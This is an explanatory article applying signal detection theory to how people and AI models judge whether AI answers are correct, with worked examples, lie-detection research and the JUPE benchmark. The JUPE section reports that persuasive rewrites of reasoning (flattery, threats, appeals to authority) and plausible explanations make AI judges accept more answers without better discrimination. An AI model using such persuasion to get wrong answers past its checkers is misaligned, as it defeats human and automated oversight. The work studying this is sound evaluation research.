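# Signal detection analysis of how well judges tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones

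## Two kinds of error, and how sensitivity and bias are computed

Signal detection theory is a statistical method for measuring how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is uncertain. It separates how well the observer discriminates from how ready the observer is to answer yes or no in general, whereas an ordinary accuracy score combines the two. Psychologists first used the method to study hearing and vision. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists other uses, including recognition memory, medical diagnosis, jury decisions, lie detection and factory inspection. More recently, researchers have applied it to people and AI models checking the answers of an AI system.

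Laws and ethical guidelines around the world demand human oversight that reliably lowers the risks of AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's job as detecting faulty outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted, to test how the design of that information affects their detection of errors. Developers also use AI models as judges in training and evaluation. People hope that a better format, such as showing the answer alone, with an explanation, or with an opposing argument, will make judges more reliable. This is hard to test because a format can make judges catch more wrong answers merely by making them suspicious of every answer.

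Signal detection theory grew out of a similar military problem. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) traces the theory's basic vocabulary to the Second World War, when a crew might have to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. In the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Wilson Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021). Until then, psychophysicists had measured sensitivity mainly by how often a listener reported a tone that was present, with rough corrections for reports of tones that were absent. Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic text.

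### Four outcomes

In the basic experiment, an experimenter assembles a set of AI answers and knows which are correct. A judge who does not know sees them one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Hit | False rejection (a "miss") |
| Answer is wrong | False acceptance (a "false alarm") | Correct rejection |

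The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The other two cells of this table follow by subtraction, since the judge wrongly rejects a share 1 − H of the correct answers and rightly rejects a share 1 − F of the wrong ones.

Neither rate means much alone. A judge who rejects every answer catches all the wrong ones, even if he can't tell them from the correct ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The perfect score could come from a person with an excellent memory or from an amnesic who says yes to every face. Distinguishing the two requires mixing new faces in with the old ones. The encyclopedia adds that researchers still make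 the mistake of testing only one kind of item surprisingly often. An experiment on AI answers makes the same mistake if it shows judges only wrong answers and counts how many they catch.

Here a correct answer is the "signal" and accepting an answer is the "yes" response. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for AI judges, and reports a case in which explanations made judges more inclined to accept answers without clearly changing, on average, how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. Other fields often treat the faulty item as the signal, so that a hit means catching a fault. The choice doesn't affect the measure of discrimination, but it flips the sign of the measure of bias, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one follows. In signal detection theory, "sensitivity"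 means the ability to discriminate, which no single rate can express, whereas in medicine it means a test's hit rate.

### The model behind the formulas

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and half sees a shape. The walker combines the sound and the shape into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that somebody is coming. That quantity varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, because both the fog and the walker's nervous system vary.

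A judge of AI answers is in much the same position. The judge follows a derivation part of the way, compares a claim with something half remembered, perhaps notices an odd step, and forms an overall impression of how likely the answer is to be correct. The strength of this impression is x. Correct answers produce a higher x on average, but a correct answer that looks strange can produce a lower x than an incorrect one that looks excellent.

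The standard version of the theory describes this with two bell curves on one scale. x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for wrong answers, and with the same spread but a higher mean for correct ones. The unit of the scale is the curves' shared standard deviation, and d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between their means. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. The curves overlap a great deal when d′ is 1 and hardly at all when it is 3.

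In the model, the judge turns a graded impression x into a verdict with a threshold t, accepting every answer whose x exceeds t and rejecting the rest. H is the portion of the correct-answer curve above t, and F is the portion of the wrong-answer curve above t. Both rates rise as t falls. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap of the two curves.

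Nobody can observe x, but H and F are enough to recover where the curves and the threshold must lie. The tool is the function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. If a share F of the wrong-answer curve lies above the threshold, the threshold must sit at t = −z(F). If a share H of the correct-answer curve lies above it, the mean of that curve must exceed the threshold by z(H). The two distances added together give the gap between the means:

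d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure of bias is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the means, where the curves cross. That point is d′/2, and subtracting it from t gives the criterion:

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

At c = 0, the judge errs at the same rate on correct and wrong answers. A positive c places the threshold to the right of the crossing point, so the judge leans toward rejecting answers, while a negative c means it leans toward accepting them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas for language models that must decide when to act, and counts a hit when the model acts and should have. Some authors drop the minus sign from c, and Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise curve instead of the crossing point, so comparing published values of c requires checking the formula behind each one.

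### Three formats compared

Suppose that an experimenter tests three formats, each on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and gets the following results.

| Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

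For format A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Their difference, d′, is 1.095, or about 1.10, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.29. For format B, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is again 1.095, but c is +0.29. For format C, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0.

Suppose A is the format in use and B is a proposed improvement, such as the same answers with a critic's objections attached. Judges are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones under B than under A, but a study that reported only errors caught would show a rise from 60% to 80%. The whole rise comes from judges raising their threshold for accepting an answer by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which also makes them reject 40% of correct answers instead of 20%. Someone who favored A could mislead readers in the same way by reporting only that A raises the acceptance of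 correct answers from 60% to 80%.

Format C separates correct from incorrect answers better than either A or B. It accepts as many correct answers as A (80) and half as many incorrect ones. It rejects as many incorrect answers as B (80) and accepts 20 more correct ones. This conclusion hardly depends on the assumption of bell curves, because a judge who only moves a threshold through overlapping impressions shifts H and F in the same direction and cannot lower one without the other. The claim that A and B are equally good depends much more on the model, because both rates differ between them and we need the model to determine how large a fall in H offsets a given fall in F.

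Overall accuracy leads to the right conclusion in this example, but it is not reliable in general. It worked here because the set held equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and because A and B lie equally far on either side of the neutral point. With another mix of answers, the same H and F would give A and B different accuracies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a case where accuracy misleads even with equal numbers. One participant in a memory test recognises 84% of old faces and correctly rejects 84% of new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but rejects only half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, although most people would conclude from their scores of 84% and 74% correct that the first has the better memory. The scores differ because the second participant has a c of about −1.

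Confusing sensitivity with bias leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality-control inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Usually this happens because their response bias has changed, so measures designed to restore sensitivity would not help. The same confusion can arise with hypnosis, which sometimes increases how much people recall but also increases their false memories. We can't tell from the hits alone whether memory improved or the subjects just became more willing to report what they were unsure of.

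### The ROC curve and its area

A single pair of rates describes a judge at one threshold. If the experimenter could hold format A fixed and move the threshold along the whole scale, H and F would both rise from 0 at the strict end, where the judge accepts nothing, to 1 at the lax end, where the judge accepts everything. Plotting H on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve is a straight diagonal for a judge who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. As d′ increases, it bows further toward the upper left corner, where the judge accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one.

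Formats A and B are two points on one curve. C lies on a higher curve, which a judge using A or B cannot reach by changing the threshold. Along the lower curve d′ is constant, and accuracy changes little with small shifts in bias but falls further with large ones. At the neutral point between A and B, a judge accepts about 71% of correct answers and 29% of wrong ones (F), for an accuracy of just under 71%, only slightly higher than at A or B. If the same judge accepts 95% of correct answers, F rises to about 71% and accuracy falls to 62%.

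Experimenters can trace the curve without running a separate session for each threshold. They ask for a graded verdict on, say, a four-step scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely correct". They compute H and F counting only the top step as acceptance, then the top two steps, then the top three. A scale with r steps therefore yields r − 1 points. Landy notes that an experimenter can instead tell observers to be conservative in one block of trials and not in another, or change what observers earn for each kind of response.

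The area under the ROC curve condenses it into one number that does not depend on any particular threshold. It normally runs from 0.5, for a judge who cannot discriminate, to 1, for one who never errs. It also has a concrete meaning. Show the judge one correct and one wrong answer side by side and ask which is correct; the area equals the proportion of such pairs that the judge would get right by picking the stronger impression. Under the equal-variance model the link with d′ takes one line to derive. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and, since two independent sources of noise add up, a standard deviation of √2. The stronger impression belongs to the correct answer whenever that difference is positive, which happens with probability

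area = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Formats A and B both give an area of about 0.78, and C gives 0.88. In a choice between two answers there is no general readiness to accept that could distort the score, though Landy points out that people can still favour one position, such as whichever stimulus came second.

d′ is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Unequal spreads do occur, and graded verdicts can reveal them, but one pair of rates cannot. Ashby and Wenger observe that the model has two free parameters and the data have two degrees of freedom, so the model fits any result perfectly. Support for the model comes instead from thousands of applications in which, they write, a stronger signal has mostly changed d′ and left the criterion alone, while a change in rewards has mostly done the opposite. Those applications largely involved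 faint lights and tones. Checking an argument may differ, because a judge who finds a plain arithmetical slip has something closer to proof than to a strong impression, and some rival models treat evidence as all or nothing. The encyclopedia defends graded evidence on the grounds that people can report confidence in fine steps, which all-or-nothing models have trouble explaining. For AI answers, both kinds of evidence probably occur, sometimes in the same test set.

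None of this justifies using simpler scores such as percent correct or H minus F, which also rest on theoretical assumptions. Each score treats certain pairs of H and F as equally good, and for most such scores this implies that evidence is not graded.

### β and the cost of each error

Older studies usually describe bias with another measure, β. It is the height of the correct-answer curve at the threshold divided by the height of the wrong-answer curve at the same point, in other words a likelihood ratio: how much more often an impression of exactly that strength comes from a correct answer than from a wrong one. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at the judge's position. Its logarithm is simple to compute:

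ln β = ½(z(F)² − z(H)²) = c × d′

Format A has a β of about 0.72, B of about 1.38, and C of exactly 1. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now prefer c, partly because a change in d′ alters β but not c. However, β is directly linked to the odds that an answer is correct. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the weakest answer that a judge still accepts has a 42% chance of being correct under format A and a 58% chance under format B.

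It may seem that a good judge would always put this figure at 50%, which means a c of 0 when both kinds of answer are equally common. That is the right policy for somebody who wants as few errors as possible and does not care which kind they are. Often the two kinds differ in price. Accepting a wrong drug dose may injure a patient, while rejecting a correct one may cost a pharmacist a few minutes. For a brainstorming aid the balance could tip the other way, since a bad suggestion does little harm and a good one lost is lost for good. Landy derives the best threshold from the value of each of the four outcomes. In terms of AI answers, the judge should accept whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

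β* = (wrong answers ÷ correct answers) × (cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a false rejection)

and the best criterion is c* = ln β* / d′. Each cost here is the difference in value between the right and the wrong response to an answer of that kind.

With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, B's threshold is the best available at its level of sensitivity if a false acceptance is 1.38 times as bad as a false rejection, and A's is the best if a false rejection is 1.38 times as bad as a false acceptance. If the penalty is instead 3 points for accepting a wrong answer and 1 point for rejecting a correct one, the errors over the 200 answers total 140 points under format A and 100 under format B. Someone who weighs the errors this way has good reason to prefer B, even though B doesn't make anyone better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An even more skeptical judge would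 do better still. At a d′ of 1.10, the best c is about +1.0, at which the judge accepts only 32 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones, for a total penalty of 86 points.

With these error costs, format C has a total cost of 80 units even at its neutral threshold, which is less than the lowest total that any threshold can achieve under A or B. Adjusting the threshold to the error costs lowers format C's total to about 63. The c that achieves this is about +0.65, less extreme than the +1.0 that suits the other two formats, although β is 3 for all three. A sensible judge gives the error costs more weight when the evidence is weaker, so two groups of judges can differ in c even when both respond appropriately to the same costs.

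Real observers seldom place their thresholds so exactly. Landy reports that when experimenters change the payoffs or the proportion of signals, people typically move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Still, an instruction to be more careful, or a fine for each wrong answer accepted, can easily move it. Someone who wants the caution of format B could therefore try asking for it under format A before adopting a new format. But no instruction that only moves the threshold will turn A into C.

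## Lie-detection experiments: how the share of wrong items changes accuracy

Psychologists who study lie detection have decades of data on a very similar judgement. An experimenter records people telling truths and lies, and judges classify each message as a truth or a lie. Truths correspond to correct AI answers, lies to wrong ones, and believing a message to accepting an answer. H is therefore the share of truths that judges believe, and F is the share of lies they believe.

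Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged strangers without a polygraph or other aid. On average, the judges classified about 54% of messages correctly, only slightly better than chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but just under 48% of the lies.

### The veracity effect

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine calls this difference the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park. Levine, Park and Steve McCornack documented it in three studies in 1999. Their judges did much better than chance on truths and often significantly worse than chance on lies, because they mostly answered "true" to both.

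Levine attributes the effect to truth bias, the tendency to presume that other people are honest. He argues that most communication is honest, so this presumption usually serves people well and only occasionally leaves them open to deceit. He measures truth bias as the share of all messages that judges call honest, and counts a share above 50% as bias. This works when half the messages are lies, but in a set with 80% truths, a perfect judge would call 80% of the messages honest and appear biased. The criterion c avoids this problem because it uses H and F separately. Bond and DePaulo report a mean d′ of 0.24, and their average rates for truths and lies imply a c of about −0.17, a mild bias toward believing messages.

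The share of lies caught is a poor way to compare judges. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 217 lay observers caught 47% of lies, almost exactly the average in Bond and DePaulo's review. But they also recognised 79% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.73, three times the review's mean.

Bond and DePaulo could separate accuracy on lies from accuracy on truths in 207 groups of judges. Groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (correlation −0.53). If the groups had differed mainly in skill, those that did well on lies would have done well on truths too. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the differences come largely from the judges' thresholds.

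The medium of a message can shift the threshold. In experiments that compared media directly, judges called messages honest less often when they read a transcript than when they saw and heard the speaker, but their ability to tell lies from truths did not differ significantly. Only five comparisons support the difference in trust, so it may not be very reliable. With silent video, however, judges were both less trusting and worse at telling lies from truths.

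Warnings also move the threshold. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) recalls helping McCornack test whether warning people about possible deception would counteract their truth bias. The warning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Levine reinterpreted the result after Park came up with the veracity effect. Suspicion makes people worse at judging truths and better at judging lies, and the losses and gains average out. The move from format A to format B in the earlier example shows the same pattern.

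### The Park–Levine model

If judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall score must depend on how many of each they see. Park and Levine turned this into a formula in 2001, and it applies to AI answers without any change. Suppose that a share p of the answers in a set are correct. The judge gets a share H of these right by accepting them. The remaining share, 1 − p, consists of wrong answers, and the judge gets a share 1 − F of those right by rejecting them. Pooled accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is therefore

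accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

It is easier to see how p matters after rearranging the terms:

accuracy = (1 − F) + p(H + F − 1)

Accuracy changes linearly with the share of correct answers, from 1 − F when every answer is wrong to H when every answer is correct. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, accuracy would rise from about 48% for a set of all lies to 61% for a set of all truths.

The slope, H + F − 1, is positive exactly when c is negative, meaning the judge leans toward acceptance. A judge with a c of 0 has a flat line and is equally accurate on any mix of answers. When a judge's accuracy changes with the mix but the judge's habits stay the same, the direction of the change shows which way the judge leans but does not measure skill.

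Levine, Rachel Kim, Park and Mikayla Hughes tested the model in 2006. They derived predictions from 50 judges at a base rate of 50% truths, then tested those predictions on 413 judges spread over eight base rates. They stated the result in their title, *Deception detection accuracy is a predictable linear function of message veracity base-rate*.

One objection was that judges in such experiments usually watch recordings, while people in ordinary life talk to the person who may be lying to them. Interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996, holds that liars notice signs of suspicion and adjust their behaviour, and that people tend to believe someone they are talking to. To address this objection, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of truths in three interactive experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base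 Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, 2014). In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, and the average correlation was 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only observed it, or whether they already knew the speaker.

Burgoon, in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, replied that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. That is a fair comment on the formula, because pooled accuracy must follow a straight line if H and F stay constant. The experiments test whether they do. If judges became more trusting as they saw more truths, H and F would both rise and the line would bend. A straight line is therefore evidence that the judges in these experiments did not adjust much to the proportion of truths.

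The model has also fit results from other people and other materials. Levine and Park (2017), in *The effects of truth–lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea*, showed Korean students videos of American students denying that they had cheated, and again found that accuracy rose linearly with the share of true denials. Serota (2011), in *Marketing Deception*, had each participant judge eight advertising claims, of which anywhere from none to all were true. The fitted line rises from 52% correct when no claim was true to 65% when all were, nearly the same rise that Bond and DePaulo's averages imply.

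A straight line accounts for 78% of the variation between Serota's nine average scores, but a curve that flattens as the number of true claims rises accounts for 94%. This may be because people who see eight claims expect at least a few to be false, and so reject some true ones. For one subset of the claims, the fitted slope was close to zero. The formula gives a slope of zero when participants accept true claims and reject false ones equally often, so they probably had no overall tendency to accept or reject those claims.

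AI models that judge human honesty can be biased toward believing people or toward suspecting them. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people called 59% to 64% of messages true, while the older models in their study, including GPT-4, did so for 67% to 99%. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 also did well on truths and poorly on lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people, varying the base rate among other factors. According to Michigan State University's summary of that work (2025), the AI judges often leaned toward suspicion and did better on lies than on truths. Such a judge becomes less accurate overall as the share of truths increases, the reverse of the human pattern.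 Researchers therefore can't infer the direction of the base-rate effect for one model from studies of people, or even of another model.

### The same two formats on three test sets

In the earlier example, format A had an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.40, and format B had an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.20. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.20p for A and 0.80 − 0.20p for B. Format C, with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20, has an accuracy of 0.80 at every value of p. The last column of this table is for a judge who rejects every answer without reading it.

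| Correct answers in the set | Format A | Format B | Format C | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 64% | 80% | 20% |

The test set in the first row has 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Under format A, the judge accepts 16 of the correct answers and rejects 48 of the wrong ones, so 64 of the 100 judgements are right. Under format B, the judge accepts 12 of the correct answers and rejects 64 of the wrong ones, so 76 are right. A researcher who used this set would conclude that B improves accuracy by 12 percentage points. With 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, A would be ahead by 12 points, and with equal numbers the two formats would be equally accurate. Judges are equally sensitive under A and B in every row (d′ = 1.10), so these results differ only because the share of wrong answers differs.

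The share of wrong answers can also hide a real difference between formats. Of the three, only C makes judges better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but when 80% of the answers are wrong, judges using C score no higher than a judge who rejects everything. When 80% are correct, a judge who accepts every answer unread would also score 80%, more than judges using A or B.

A test set of difficult questions can easily contain mostly wrong answers, while the same AI system may be right nearly all the time on the questions people actually ask. An advantage in pooled accuracy on such a test set can then become a disadvantage in use, even if judges behave exactly as they did in the experiment.

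Lie-detection researchers have mostly avoided this problem by showing judges equal numbers of lies and truths. In Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw exactly half of each. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the review in light of Levine's theory and discusses the implications of this even split. Levine objects that averaging accuracy over truths and lies hides how differently people do on each, and that conclusions about accuracy at one base rate do not carry over to another. Bond and DePaulo point out that percent correct, as they calculated it, correlates at 0.988 with d′ across studies, and they reassure researchers who have been using it.

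These positions are compatible because they concern different uses of percent correct. Percent correct on a balanced set works well for ranking groups of judges by their ability to discriminate, as long as the judges' leanings are moderate. It can't predict how often the same judges will be right when lies are rare.

### When judges expect few errors

So far H and F have stayed fixed while the mix of answers changed. In practice, a judge may learn that an AI system is nearly always right and accept its answers more readily. That changes H and F, and the Park–Levine formula does not predict by how much.

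Signal detection theory does give the threshold that a judge should choose in order to be right as often as possible. An answer exactly at that threshold is as likely to be wrong as correct, since otherwise moving the threshold would gain more right judgements than it lost. The odds that such an answer is correct are β × p/(1 − p), so β must equal (1 − p)/p. Dividing ln β by d′, as in the earlier discussion of costs, gives

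c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

As correct answers become more common, c falls and the judge should accept more.

Suppose that d′ is 1 and that 900 out of 1,000 answers are correct. The best c is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. With this threshold, the judge accepts about 897 of the 900 correct answers and catches only 4 or 5 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90.1%, barely above the 90% it would get by accepting every answer unread. A judge with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would catch 69 of the wrong answers but also reject 278 correct ones, which would lower its accuracy to 69%.

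The most accurate judge is therefore nearly useless for catching errors. Rewarding checkers for their share of right decisions would encourage them to stop checking. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the neutral threshold is the best choice here, because the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity of errors.

People are less likely to find things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had observers search cluttered pictures for targets. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. The target is the signal in such experiments, so a miss corresponds to accepting a wrong AI answer.

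Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) and found that the effect was a shift in criterion, with no change in sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade observers to adopt a better criterion failed. Short retraining periods during the search worked. In these periods, targets were common and observers learned after each picture whether they had been right. The observers then kept a better criterion when targets became rare again. The effect also appears in medical practice. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary screening work, and 12% when half the cases in the set showed cancer.

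The evidence from lie detection is less consistent. *Does information about the frequency of lying impact perceptions of honesty?* describes an experiment in which 114 participants watched a researcher discuss how often people lie. Those who heard that a few people tell most of the lies came to believe that lying was less common, but their verdicts did not change. In another experiment, participants first learned how well behavioural cues indicated honesty, and then heard either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. This information shifted their verdicts in the direction it suggested when the cues were uninformative, but had little or no effect when the cues were good. This fits the formula, in which a lower d′ gives the base rate more weight.

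In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied the share of fabricated speeches in experiments with 2,215 participants in total. They found no statistically significant effect on how well participants told real speeches from fabricated ones.

Experience may explain much of the difference between lie detection and visual search. The typical lie-detection judge in Bond and DePaulo's review saw 16 messages, too few to learn much about how common lies were. Observers in visual search see far longer series and, in many experiments, learn immediately when they have made a mistake. Someone who checks an AI system's answers every working day is closer to the visual-search observer. A test session with a few dozen answers, half of them wrong, would therefore probably overstate how many errors the same person would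 catch in daily use.

Most experiments also make judges more suspicious than usual just by asking for a verdict. Levine notes that participants almost never suspect research assistants who pose as fellow participants, and that their accuracy at detecting this face-to-face lie is near zero. People who use a chatbot for work may be in a similar position, since nobody asks them after each answer whether they believe it.

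*Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* predicts accuracy near 100% in settings with very little deception. This could not happen if judges' rates stayed fixed, because judges with Bond and DePaulo's average H would get only 61% right even if nobody lied. Accuracy approaches 100% only if people believe nearly everything, in which case they also catch almost no lies.

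### Balanced accuracy and predictive value

The simplest way to remove the effect of the mix is to calculate the score for correct and wrong answers separately and take the plain average:

balanced accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F)

Balanced accuracy equals pooled accuracy on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong items. It is 70% for formats A and B and 80% for format C, whatever test set the experimenter used. Bond and DePaulo calculated percent correct this way, so the minority of studies with unequal numbers of lies and truths did not distort their average.

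Balanced accuracy corrects for the share of wrong answers in the test set, but not for how that share shifts the judges' thresholds. The judge with a d′ of 1 has a balanced accuracy of 69% at the neutral threshold. At the best threshold for a set with 90% correct answers, it falls to 52%, close to chance, although d′ is still 1 if the bell-curve model holds. However, when a judge accepts nearly every answer, a handful of judgements can change the estimate of d′ considerably.

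People who rely on a checker usually want to know something else, namely how likely an answer is to be correct once the checker has accepted it. This is a predictive value, and it depends on the base rate in use:

chance that an accepted answer is correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The calculation is simpler in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by H/F, which is 2 for format A, 3 for B and 4 for C. If the odds are even beforehand, acceptance under A raises them to 2 to 1, a 67% probability that the answer is correct.

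| Correct answers in use | Accepted answers that are correct: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |

The base rate makes more difference here than the format does. If a system is right 80% of the time, its answers that pass the weakest check are far more trustworthy than answers that pass the best check from a system that is right 20% of the time. Judges are equally sensitive under A and B, but they are stricter under B and accept fewer wrong answers, so B's accepted answers are more likely to be correct in every row. A does better on rejected answers. When half the answers are wrong, 75% of the answers rejected under A are wrong, compared with 67% under B. A report that gives only one of the two predictive values can therefore make either A or B look better.

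Bond and DePaulo found that judges were right 54% of the time when they called a message true and 56% of the time when they called it a lie. They included only judges who saw equal numbers of truths and lies, because the results depend so heavily on the base rate. If only one message in ten were a lie, the average accuracy rates for truths and lies would mean that about 91% of the messages judges believed would be true, hardly more than the 90% of all messages that were true. Only 12% of the messages they called lies would be lies. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* warns of large numbers of false accusations in such settings, and asks researchers to report accuracy on lies and truths separately, along with the proportion of each.

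Even the best of the three formats has this problem when the AI system is reliable. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 answers are correct and that judges using format C make errors at the rates measured in the experiment. They catch 16 of the 20 wrong answers but also reject 196 correct ones, so only about one in 13 of the answers they reject is wrong. Judges who learn this have a reason to reject fewer answers, but unless they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they will also catch fewer of the wrong ones.

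## Explanations shown to AI judges: the JUPE experiment

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer or justify the answer afterwards, and developers who use a second model as a judge often show it this text too. The text could help the judge check the answer, or it could merely make the answer look better. To distinguish these effects, Cai and colleagues built JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark that keeps the answer the same and changes only the accompanying text.

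### Design and controls

The judges were fourteen multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Six are proprietary models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families. The other eight have open weights and 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, but no reference answer. It chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the experimenters counted the two favourable verdicts as acceptance.

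The questions came from six existing datasets of medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered 180 of them for the main set, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The wrong answers are therefore real mistakes like those a judge would meet in practice. GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the fourteen judges. Although the mistakes were its own, it caught only 18% of them without explanations, the lowest share of any judge.

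One question is which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the candidate answer is Ethiopia. The judges saw this answer alone and with several kinds of text. A plain justification is an explanation of 80 to 100 words, in this case that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it. A chain of thought is the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote while working out the answer. A persuasive argument is that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 rhetorical techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority.

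Two controls test whether the text's content matters. The vacuous control is a generic paragraph about "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" that would fit any picture and supports no particular answer. The mismatched control is a chain of thought from another question in the same domain. For example, a judge considering Ethiopia's GDP reads about the burden of disease in Tajikistan. This text has the style and vocabulary of real reasoning but no bearing on the answer.

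### How the verdicts changed

The table gives the mean rates over the fourteen judges, and the mean changes in c and d′ compared with no explanation.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26) |
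| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 (−0.10 to +0.31) |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 (−0.08 to +0.20) |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 (−0.07 to +0.10) |
| Mismatched text | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 (−0.16 to +0.25) |

With any of the three plausible texts, the judges rejected 12 to 14 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but also 11 or 12 points fewer correct ones. Accuracy over the whole set fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Looking only at the wrong answers would therefore exaggerate how much worse the judges became at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

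Readers can check the published analysis using the mean rates. Without an explanation, the judges accept 76.7% of correct answers (H) and 57.6% of wrong ones (F). z(0.767) is 0.729 and z(0.576) is 0.192, so d′ is 0.537 and c is −0.46. With a plain justification, H is 87.4% and F is 70.3%. z(0.874) is 1.146 and z(0.703) is 0.533, so d′ is 0.613 and c is −0.84. By this calculation, c falls by 0.38 and d′ rises by 0.08. The figures in the table differ slightly because Cai and colleagues computed both measures for each judge and then averaged the results.

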